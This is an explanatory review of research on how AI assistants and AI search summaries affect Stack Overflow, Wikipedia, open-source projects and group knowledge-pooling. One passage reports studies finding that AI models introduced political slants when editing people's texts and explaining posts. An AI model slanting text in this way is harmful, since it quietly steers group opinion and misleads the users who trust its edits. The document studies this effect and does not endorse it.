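For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Myokyung Han and three colleagues measured the difficulty of questions about the programming language Python. They randomly sampled 30 questions a day from late 2020 to November 2025, or 54,600 in all. Four people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced, and all agreed on 124 of them. The researchers checked a language model against those 124, then used it to label the whole sample.

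The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

The 124 test questions were probably the easiest to classify, so we don't know how well the model handled ambiguous ones. Questions also got harder by other measures, but by much less. Across 13 languages, the code in questions had 4.9% more branches and loops after three years than the earlier trend implied. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, analysed about six million posts, comparing the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. After six months, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation, and Java questions were harder by 11% of a standard deviation.

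All these results describe the average question or each group's share of a shrinking total. The table shows estimates of how many questions of each kind people asked, calculated by multiplying PPC Land's annual counts for the whole site by the Python shares. The estimates are based on the assumption that the shares changed steadily over the three years.

| Year | All questions | Basic (estimate) | Advanced (estimate) |
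|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | 450,000 | 200,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 230,000 | 170,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 13,000 | 50,000 |

On this estimate, advanced questions fell by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2025, and basic ones by 97%. Advanced questions would have fallen by about half even if all 109,000 questions in 2025 had been advanced, so their decline doesn't depend on the later shares. The table probably overstates how many advanced questions remained, because Han and colleagues found that code complexity rose less in languages with fewer questions.

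The number of advanced questions fell fairly slowly until 2024 and then dropped by almost two-thirds in a year. People may have taken easy questions to AI first and harder ones later, as the models improved. They may also have stopped posting hard questions because fewer experts were answering.

### Common topics and new combinations

Han and colleagues expected AI to replace questions fastest on topics with plenty of training material. They compared the fifth of Python tags used most before ChatGPT with the fifth used least. Among the popular tags, the basic share fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week after the release, or about 20 points over three years. Among the rare tags, the extra fall was 0.11 points a week and was not statistically significant.

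They conclude that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in the popular topics, but the two estimates, 0.13 and 0.11, are nearly the same. Rare tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so the estimate for them is bound to be noisy, and a similar decline there could easily have failed the significance test.

Comparisons between whole subjects support the idea better. Among 30 programming languages, those with more questions before ChatGPT tended to lose them faster, which agrees with what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found using GitHub projects. Burtch and colleagues also found large falls in questions about self-contained coding topics, such as Python and the web-design language CSS. Questions about cloud services and business software fell less. Their answers often depend on how a particular company has set up its systems, information ChatGPT did not have.

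Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of the Wharton School studied novelty in 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

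So both the number and the share of novel questions grew at first, though the site lost about six familiar questions for each novel one it gained. The growth can't have lasted, because a rise of 1,672, or 3.9%, implies about 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand, and in 2025 the site received only about 9,100 questions a month in total.

Tags also only roughly indicate whether an answer would teach anyone something new. Mara's question about dates would carry the same tags as thousands of older ones, so it would count as an existing topic even if she were the first to notice the changed default. A routine question with an unusual combination of tags would count as novel. Some of the 10,669 missing questions a month could therefore have produced new knowledge.

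### Did only beginners leave?

If ChatGPT had replaced only beginners' questions, experienced users would have kept posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison with other sites separately for users grouped by how many times they had posted before. They left out the Chinese site, which had no data on experience.

| Author's previous posts | Estimated fall in posts |
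|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

First-time posters declined least. These figures combine questions and answers, so experts may have posted less partly because there were fewer questions to answer.

There was also no sign in the votes that the site had mainly lost poor posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked each post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) five weeks after it appeared. The proportion of questions with negative scores did not fall. Good questions briefly became slightly more common, mostly in place of questions with a score of zero, and the scores of answers did not change.

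By contrast, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that simple questions and those of low or middling quality were more likely to disappear, and that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially. The effects were stronger among inexperienced users. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT also improved some of the remaining questions by reducing the time and searching people needed before they posted. Burtch and colleagues similarly found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer members were leaving.

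The studies may disagree about newcomers partly because they define the term differently. Burtch and colleagues used the age of an account, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted previous posts. Someone who joined in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is an old member by the first measure and a new one by the second. Beginners may also have left the comparison sites for ChatGPT, which would make Stack Overflow's loss of beginners look smaller than it was.

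The results on difficulty and votes are easier to reconcile, because a hard question isn't necessarily a useful one. A simple question that puzzles thousands of people can collect more votes than a hard one that only a few specialists understand. Losing the simple question may hurt readers more, unless an assistant can answer it for all of them.

### Did people who used to ask start answering?

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) grouped Stack Overflow users by their posts in the year before ChatGPT's release. Among people with at least ten posts, 11,324 were habitual askers, whose posts were at least 80% questions, and 20,650 were habitual answerers, whose posts were at least 80% answers. About 95% of the 926,739 people who posted that year had fewer than ten posts, so they belonged to neither group.

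Habitual answerers' weekly average dropped from about 3.6 answers each to 3.4 immediately after the release, then kept falling. A year later, it was about a quarter below the level implied by the earlier trend.

Among habitual askers, the average number of answers rose from about 1.1 a week to nearly 1.3, while the number of questions fell slightly. The average rose mainly because the 4,506 people who stopped answering had written few answers each. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI helped some people contribute who had lacked the knowledge or confidence, but their breakdown shows that only 611 habitual askers began answering. Another 2,802 answered in both years and wrote almost exactly as much as before. By these figures, the group's total fell from about 16,000 answers in the year before the release to about 9,100 in the year after.

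Some of this loss would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues selected people who had been active in one year, and some of them would have lost interest by the next.

The remaining answers from habitual askers became slightly more similar to ones that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same questions, while those from habitual answerers did not. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. The acceptance rate fell by about two percentage points for habitual askers' answers, from roughly a third, and rose by about two points for habitual answerers' answers, from roughly 40%.

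Kim and colleagues found no sign that the habitual askers were taking on unusually hard questions or facing more competition. They suggest that some answers may have contained AI errors. In a study they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information, though the study tested an early version. Questioners may also have come to trust established members more.

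Competition fell for both groups because fewer answers were already on the page when somebody replied. This makes it easier for a new answer to be accepted, but gives readers fewer alternatives to compare.

### Does a smaller forum answer hard questions better?

In Zhu's model, dark pools attract mainly routine trades, and the orders left on the exchange become more informative. Stack Overflow changed similarly during the first few months, as familiar questions declined and novel ones increased slightly. This probably made it easier for experts to spot the questions that needed their help.

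But an exchange has a market maker who will trade with whoever remains, while nobody on a forum has to answer questions. Volunteers also get less recognition when readers leave, and according to Sharma, "The routine questions are what generates traffic." Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced members and experts reduced their answers more than their questions, and suggest the smaller audience as a reason.

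At first, the number of answers per question on Stack Overflow barely fell. Helic and Santos counted 1.28 in the year to May 2022 and 1.25 in the following year, the second half of which came after ChatGPT's release. These figures are weak evidence about 2025, when the site was far smaller.

A longer record comes from Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain network. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) examined all 54,637 questions posted there from 2016 to 2025. The median wait in the table covers only questions that received an answer.

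| Year | Questions | Never answered | Median wait for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10,392 | 14% | 1.4 hours |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 21% | 2.6 hours |
| 2021 | 7,488 | 25% | 4.5 hours |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 18% | 3.4 hours |
| 2023 | 4,988 | 19% | 5.1 hours |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 20% | 8.4 hours |
| 2025 | 873 | 31% | 12.8 hours |

After 2022, the number of questions fell by 90%, yet people waited almost four times as long for an answer. Low volume alone doesn't explain the delay, since the site received fewer questions in 2020 than in 2023, but people got answers in about half the time.

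Harder questions could take longer to answer. Abdelaziz found that the mix of topics barely affected how often people accepted an answer, but questions within a topic could still have become harder. After 2022, people were also more likely to include code and error messages, which should have made their questions easier to answer.

Experts had begun to leave before ChatGPT arrived. Members with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. Their share recovered to 23.6% in 2025, though that year had only 212 accepted answers. Interest in Ethereum rises and falls with the cryptocurrency market. Questions fell by 64% between 2018 and 2020, during an earlier slump, and another slump began in 2022. Abdelaziz therefore can't separate AI's effect on the number of questions from the market's.

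The share of answered questions with an accepted answer is a less reliable sign of trouble. It fell from 60% in 2016 to 40% in 2022 and 35% in 2025. An asker who solves the problem with an assistant while waiting may never return to accept an answer, even a correct one.

### Where would the next experts come from?

Newcomers to the Ethereum site fared worst. In 2022, people with fewer than ten reputation points accepted an answer to 21% of their questions, compared with 70% for those with at least 10,000. By 2025, the rates were 9% and 66%. Part of this gap arises because people earn reputation when others vote for their questions. Abdelaziz also measured reputation when collecting the data, so recent members had had less time to earn it.

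Better-written questions would probably close little of the gap. Among people with similar reputations asking about the same topic in the same period, those who included code in their questions accepted an answer about five percentage points more often. None of the other six features Abdelaziz tested, such as a longer description or an error message, made as much difference.

Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing the easy problems through which they used to enter a technical field. Novices could practise answering these questions as well as ask them. By the earlier estimates, the number of new basic questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 1,200 a day in 2022 to about 35 a day in 2025.

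Of the 4,016 habitual askers in Kim and colleagues' study who had answered no questions in the year before ChatGPT's release, 15% answered at least one in the year after. The study has no comparable figure for an earlier year, so we can't tell whether that is unusually low.

Han and colleagues report that the extra pay associated with knowing a particular programming language fell more for junior developers than for senior ones in 11 of 17 languages, a possible sign of harm to beginners' careers. This is weak evidence. If juniors and seniors had been equally likely to lose more in each language, juniors would have lost more in at least 11 about one time in six. Salaries also depend on other factors, such as hiring and interest rates.

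Beginners may learn at least as much from an assistant as from a forum. The medical trainees who had AI help with their first scans were later more accurate at reading scans unaided. But Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggesting that relying too heavily on AI may make people worse at understanding and debugging code.

Xue and colleagues found that Stack Overflow attracted fewer new users after ChatGPT's release and kept fewer of its existing ones. A forum can survive losing its experts if some of the people they helped take over. But programmers who learn in private chats have less reason to join, and the forum gains nothing from their skills if they don't.

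## What happens to websites when search answers without a visit?

A forum can lose readers even while people keep searching for answers. Suppose Mara types her date problem into Google, and an AI summary above the results gives her the setting that restores the date order. She doesn't need to open the forum page, so she doesn't see the comment about old Excel files or add one of her own.

Visits bring websites advertising money and subscribers. Some visitors report mistakes or, on Wikipedia, fix them, and a few become regular editors. A larger audience may also encourage people who already contribute, according to earlier research on Wikipedia cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026).

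### The paradox of re-use

This worry is older than chatbots. Dario Taraborelli introduced the "paradox of re-use" in a 2015 conference talk, as the blogger nmvg recounts in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*. The more other services use Wikipedia's content, the less people need to visit Wikipedia, and its new editors come from its visitors. At the time, the main alternative to visiting was a box in Google's results that quoted Wikipedia.

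In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) ran two experiments whose purpose they concealed from participants. When Google couldn't show Wikipedia content, people clicked on Google's results significantly less often, which suggests that they found Google less useful. Google sent Wikipedia many of its readers, but significantly fewer when it displayed Wikipedia's content on its results page. Google would therefore be worse off if Wikipedia deteriorated, though it would share that loss with every other service that relies on Wikipedia.

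### Clicks with and without a summary

Google made its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, a standard part of US search in May 2024. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, then repeated their 68,879 searches in April to see which produced a summary, and 18% did. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

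Part of that gap could come from the kinds of search that produce summaries. Google summarised 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound just wants a number. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for the wording of each search and each person's habits. For searches that were neither questions nor sentences, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. The gap was narrower for longer searches. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

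Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested causation with a randomised experiment. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI summary before the person could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google's normal pages. Over two weeks, these two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced a summary for about 42% of them. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

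| Type of search | Summaries shown | Summaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google put a summary at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Google put a summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Across all searches that produced a summary, showing it reduced clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, or by 38%. The share of these searches that led to no outside website rose from 54% to 72%. When Google produced no summary, the extension had nothing to remove and the groups behaved almost identically, so some other difference between them is unlikely to explain the result.

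Only summaries at the top of the page detectably reduced clicks. But Google chose where to put them, so moving a summary down the page might not restore the lost clicks.

If summaries reduce clicks only on the searches where they appear, these figures imply about 16% fewer clicks across all searches. That loss would grow if Google summarised more searches. A third group in the experiment had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and those who kept using it clicked on outside websites even less. But many dropped out or found ways around it, so the people who remained may not have been typical.

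### Google's reply

Google has long maintained that its AI summaries don't take clicks from websites, as Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise Google's argument that the summaries make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that their links send people to helpful pages. Google also says the visits websites still get are of higher quality.

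The experiment did not support this in the short term. People who saw summaries searched no more often than people who didn't. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and report that summaries did not change how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left immediately. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

Removing the summaries didn't make people less satisfied with their searches either, and over 95% reported no change or weren't sure if there was one. But they rated their searches as a whole after the two weeks, so their ratings might not reflect a few seconds saved on some searches. Two weeks is also too short to show whether better answers would lead people to search more over several years.

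### Publishers' own figures

Publishers and analytics firms report some much larger losses, but they have no comparison group to show how much AI contributed. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Summaries can't account for most of that figure, because over half of the searches in the experiment that would have had a summary led to no outside website even when the extension removed the summary.

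Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. This shows how lost visits can reduce the number of people paid to gather information. But two of those three years had passed before Google launched its AI summaries across the US. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of publishers from a more relevant period, in which the median publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Other factors, such as changes in how Google ranks pages, may also have contributed to that decline.

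### Wikipedia's visitors from search

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe, where the summaries did not become a standard part of search until 2025.

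In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%, from 624 to 557. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, so English articles lost about 5.5% relative to German ones (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The loss relative to French articles was 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

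A loss of 5% is compatible with the much larger effect in the experiment, because many of these visitors lived outside the US, used another search engine or made searches that produced no summary. The 5% estimate is uncertain. Most of the fall in visits also occurred in the German and French editions, so most of it had other causes. The researchers had only five months of earlier data to check whether the editions normally move together, and a modest drift between them after May could make the result indistinguishable from zero. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a loss of 16.5%.

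Wikipedia's own side has also complained that summaries replace visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Miller's October 2025 post on Wikipedia's user trends among the sources for this view. Total page views can't settle the matter, since they can fall even if people learn as much from Wikipedia as before. For example, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) cites research that found a lasting drop in page views when Wikipedia began letting readers preview articles without opening them.

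AI summaries may even help some websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. They suggest Reddit benefits because the summaries often link to it, whereas it seldom ranked near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked highly, so it had more to lose.

### Did Wikipedia lose edits as well?

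Chatbots could draw people away from Wikipedia even if search stayed the same. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for signs of this in the articles that ChatGPT could most easily replace. They gave GPT-3.5 the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and asked it to write an encyclopedia article for each. They scored how closely each version matched the real article, and classified articles above the median score as similar and the rest as dissimilar.

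The researchers compared how views and edits changed in the two groups between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Among articles up to six months old, similar ones each lost about 29,000 views and about seven edits a month relative to dissimilar ones. The 95% confidence interval for edits runs from a loss of 14 to a very slight gain. Among articles more than ten months old, views still fell clearly, but the estimated effect on edits was close to zero. The abstract reports a greater decline in editing, while the main text describes the evidence as suggestive.

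These losses are relative, because activity on the similar articles hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while views and edits of the dissimilar ones rose. Nearly all the articles in the six-month comparison appeared after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the dissimilar ones probably included many about later events. A year with more news could have caused some of the gap even if no one had left Wikipedia for ChatGPT.

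Reeves, Yin and Simperl found no fall in Wikipedia's views, visitors, edits or editors in the year after ChatGPT's release. They studied 12 languages, six of them spoken mainly in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. Views and visitors rose, but by less in the languages of countries with access to ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues argue that such totals hide differences between articles. Both results could be right, since a loss confined to a few thousand articles would barely change the totals for an encyclopedia of millions.

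Over a longer period, ChatGPT looks like a minor influence on editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Monthly edits to articles peaked around 2007 and have since fallen by about 55%. After ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to their discussion pages fell by 25%, but the long-term trends did not change. This comparison can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing, because article edits are the baseline.

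Edit counts could also hold steady while human contributions fall. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on Wikipedia editing as muted, but cites estimates that AI wrote a growing share of the text in new articles. English Wikipedia's editors decided to block such text in March 2026.

### Open-source software with more users and fewer visitors

Open-source software is code that anyone can use and modify for free. The people who maintain it often benefit when users read the instructions, report bugs or discover a paid extra. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI coding tools let people use the software without this kind of contact. An AI agent can choose and install a package of code without its user ever learning the package's name.

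Their clearest example is Tailwind CSS, a package for styling websites. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Questions about it on Stack Overflow also fell, but so did questions about most topics there. One company's revenue can fall for many reasons, so this example shows that a product can lose revenue while its use grows, but not how often AI is the cause.

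*Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a forum post, quotes an article describing broader evidence from the same researchers. Packages that six coding models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

The prediction that AI will shrink open source comes from a mathematical model:

1. Developers pay to build a project before they know how good it will be. They publish it only if they expect enough reward from users to cover the cost of packaging and maintaining it.
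2. Users choose a package, then decide whether to use it directly or through an AI. Only direct users bring the developer any reward.
3. AI makes software cheaper to build, which encourages new projects, but it also reduces the number of direct users.

If 70% of use goes through AI, then with the paper's preferred values, the cost of building software falls by about 12% and the reward for publishing it falls by 70%. The model then implies 70% fewer published packages. With far fewer packages to choose from, users end up about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each package about 49% more useful to them.

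This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI users bring developers no reward. If developers use AI but everyone else still uses packages directly, the model predicts more projects of higher average quality. Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work, and much of that may not depend on who reads the instructions. The estimate of how much users value variety comes from a study of video games, so the 36% is only an illustration.

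Newer data don't show the predicted decline so far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tracks new packages in public collections for three programming languages. After December 2022, additions dropped about 36% below their earlier trend for Python and about 50% below for Rust, while Ruby showed no clear immediate drop. But growth picked up in all three from around February 2025, when coding agents began to spread. Many of the new packages may have no users besides their authors. Koren and colleagues' model also predicts a surge of low-quality projects, at least while AI is mainly a tool for developers.

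### From lost visits to lost accuracy

The randomised experiment shows that AI summaries reduce visits, but the number of edits a website loses depends heavily on which readers stop visiting. Suppose that 90,000 of a site's 100,000 readers want a quick fact and 10,000 read closely. If one in 10,000 quick readers and one in 100 close readers make an edit, the site gets 109 edits. It loses about half an edit if summaries take away 5,000 quick readers, compared with 50 edits if they take away 5,000 close readers. Lyu and colleagues cite research showing that most people come to Wikipedia for something quick. This may be why its readership has responded more clearly than its editing.

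The evidence is weaker still on whether the remaining pages have become less accurate. None of these studies of Wikipedia and open source measured accuracy. The number of contributions is a poor proxy for it, because some contributions make more work than they save. Koren and colleagues note that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop". Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that did not exist.

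Any loss of accuracy could also take years to appear. Lyu and colleagues expect editors to react more slowly than readers, and even after an article's last editor leaves, it can stay accurate until the facts change. For example, the mayor's name on a small town's page can remain correct until the next election.

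## When can an AI intermediary improve what a group knows?

Public sites missed much of what people knew even before AI began to draw their readers away. Stack Overflow members need 50 reputation points to comment on other people's posts and 125 to vote a post down. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues report in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026) that fewer than 40% of active users have enough points to do either. The person who knew that Mara's setting failed on old Excel files might not have been one of them. Moderators closed many newcomers' questions, and others went unanswered, including 31% of those posted on the Ethereum site in 2025.

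An AI assistant helps beginners at any hour, with no entry requirements, and it can combine more forum posts, manuals and research papers than any one reader would have time to open.

AI systems can also discover things. In 2026, they proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. No forum could have produced these proofs by pooling its members' knowledge, because none of them knew the answer. Once a computer has checked a proof and somebody has published it, other people can build on it without having to trust the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this kind of contribution in their model of knowledge collapse, and in their model even a small one prevents complete collapse.

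Bringing together what different people already know is a separate skill, and AI systems are less consistently good at it.

### Can AI agents learn from one another's trades?

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI agents could pool scattered information by betting against one another. In each market, three agents traded on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Each agent knew one or two of the facts, but together they could determine the answer with certainty.

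A Yes share paid £1 if the answer was yes and nothing if it was no. Agents traded with an automated market maker, which set the price by a formula:

price of Yes = e^(0.01Y) / (e^(0.01Y) + e^(0.01N))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that the market maker has sold. If the price of a Yes share starts at 50p, buying 110 of them costs about £69 and raises the price to 75p. An agent that thinks Yes has a 75% chance should stop there, because the next share would cost more than its expected payout. The next trader can therefore infer from the price what the latest trader believes, and learn from it.

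In the version that Galanis calls hard, each agent knew one fact, and the answer was yes only if all three were true, which they were. Ideal traders would reason as follows:

1. The first agent knows that its own fact is true. The other two are both true with a chance of 25%, so it sets the price at 25p.
2. The second agent sees that the price isn't zero and concludes that the first agent's fact is true. Its own is true as well, so it raises the price to 50p.
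3. The third agent works out that both earlier facts are true, adds its own, and raises the price to £1.

In the easy version, two true facts were enough for a yes answer, so the second agent could already be certain. In the medium version, all three facts again had to be true, but the last agent knew that its own fact was false.

The very hard version was based on a well-known logic puzzle. The answer was yes only if exactly two of the facts A, B and C were true. Each of the three agents knew a different pair of these facts. All three facts were true, so each agent saw two true ones and initially gave yes a 50% chance.

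The third agent could still work out the answer. If C had been false, the second agent would have known that A was true and C was false. It would also have known that B was true, because the first agent would have set the price at zero if B and C had both been false. The second agent would then have raised the price to £1. But it left the price at 50p, so C must be true and the answer is no.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, using eight models in twelve teams, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 10p of the correct one.

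| Version | Four most capable teams, January | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The last agent to trade in the medium markets could tell the answer from its own fact, so the perfect score there is limited evidence of pooling. The hard markets are a better test of pooling, and the April models succeeded in only about half of them.

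In the very hard markets, the April models mainly avoided confident mistakes. The share of markets that ended within 10p of the wrong answer fell from 30% for all the January teams to 10% for the April teams. The share that ended near 50p, a price that favours neither answer, rose from 38% to 66%.

People might do no better than the models. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning, and an analysis of 664 laboratory markets in which prices reflected less than half of traders' private information. But no people traded in Galanis's markets, so we can't directly compare them with the models. Developers have also released stronger models since April.

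Letting the agents post public comments didn't make prices more accurate, although an honest exchange of facts would have settled every question. The agents were competing for profit and tended to write much less in public than in their private notes. A single assistant that received all three facts would only have needed to count how many were true. These results are therefore more relevant to agents that act for rival owners than to an assistant that everyone confides in.

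Such a market also needs a sponsor, because the market maker loses about £75 on average to the three agents when the price reaches the correct answer.

### AI-written statements for a group

An AI can also ask people for their views and write a statement on the group's behalf. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator that did this for small groups. According to the summary in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), the statements increased agreement and reduced division. Seeing one another's opinions without the mediator did not have the same effect.

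Huq and colleagues then studied whether AI help could change whom people talk to. In four three-minute rounds, 711 US residents discussed divisive political topics in small online chat rooms and could switch rooms. Some participants received suggested messages based only on their own opinions, while others received suggestions that also reflected the opinions of others in the room.

People sorted themselves by opinion with the first kind of suggestion about as much as before, and significantly less with the second. This happened even though many of them used few or no suggestions. In a later experiment, instructing people to write in the same considerate way had no detectable effect on sorting.

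Conversations that mix people with different opinions more could help a group pool evidence, because those people may know different things. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of a divided society, the majority had too much influence partly because its members mostly heard from one another. But Huq and colleagues measured sorting and the tone of messages, and Tessler and colleagues' result concerns agreement, which can increase even when the group is wrong.

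An AI that writes for a group can also change the group's opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that several popular families of AI models introduced a slant when they edited people's texts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In the paper's mathematical model, a social network can amplify such a slant and shift the opinion of the whole group. The paper also examined a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. It found a pro-life bias in the explanations of posts about abortion and traced it to specific design choices. A platform could therefore correct such a slant or add one deliberately.

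### What an AI company can learn from private chats

The company that runs a popular assistant can see when forty programmers paste in the same broken date code. If some of them write back that the first suggestion failed and explain what worked, the company could also learn the solution.

At that point the company has only collected the information. The group knows more once the forty-first programmer or the library's maintainers can use it. The company could train its next model on the chats, which would give its own customers the solution, but they wouldn't see how many people had reported the problem or what else those people had tried. Users of other assistants would get nothing. A public list of common problems would help everybody, including the company's competitors, so the company has a reason not to publish one.

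Coding tools already retain some knowledge from past work. In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, goncalovelosa points out that Cursor keeps a record of earlier debugging work and Claude keeps track of a project, but each company's memory is separate. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) suggests that knowledge may move from forums to AI companies' private logs, official documentation and individuals' own writing; only the logs would be closed to outsiders.

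Some chat data is public. Researchers can examine what people ask and how the answers change in WildChat, the collection of conversations that Qiu and colleagues used to study diversity. But WildChat is a research archive, and a programmer with a broken date setting would struggle to find a tested solution in it.

Publishing more would create a conflict between privacy and usefulness. Mara's chat might include customers' names or her employer's code. A company could avoid exposing anyone by publishing only summaries of problems that at least 50 people had raised. But that rule would leave out a problem that appeared yesterday and had affected only three people, and a public record would help most at that early stage.

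### Keeping judgements independent

Several designs aim to keep AI's benefits while preventing a particular loss. Acemoglu and colleagues' models suggest deliberately vaguer advice, slower updating and local aggregators. Asking people for their own judgement before they see an AI's answer is a simpler way to stop them from copying its mistakes.

*Beyond AI advice* tested a version of this for questions with two possible answers. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice either, decides. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

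Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in another 38%. If a second person settles the disagreements, they get 70% of them right, which adds 26.6 points and brings accuracy to 82.6%.

Now suppose one person decides alone after seeing the AI's advice. In the paper's data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the person would be right 75.4% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

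The researchers compared the two methods using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was about 4.5 points, smaller than in the example because people and AI often made the same mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time.

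The main drawback is that the method needs a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also works badly when people know little about the question. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so a second person's answer was close to chance. Three forms of AI advice with explanations did better than the method on that task.

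Independent judgements are most useful for diagnoses, forecasts and other decisions where people have their own evidence. A doctor, for example, can make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Mara consulted an assistant because she didn't know what was wrong, so guessing first would take time and might add little evidence.

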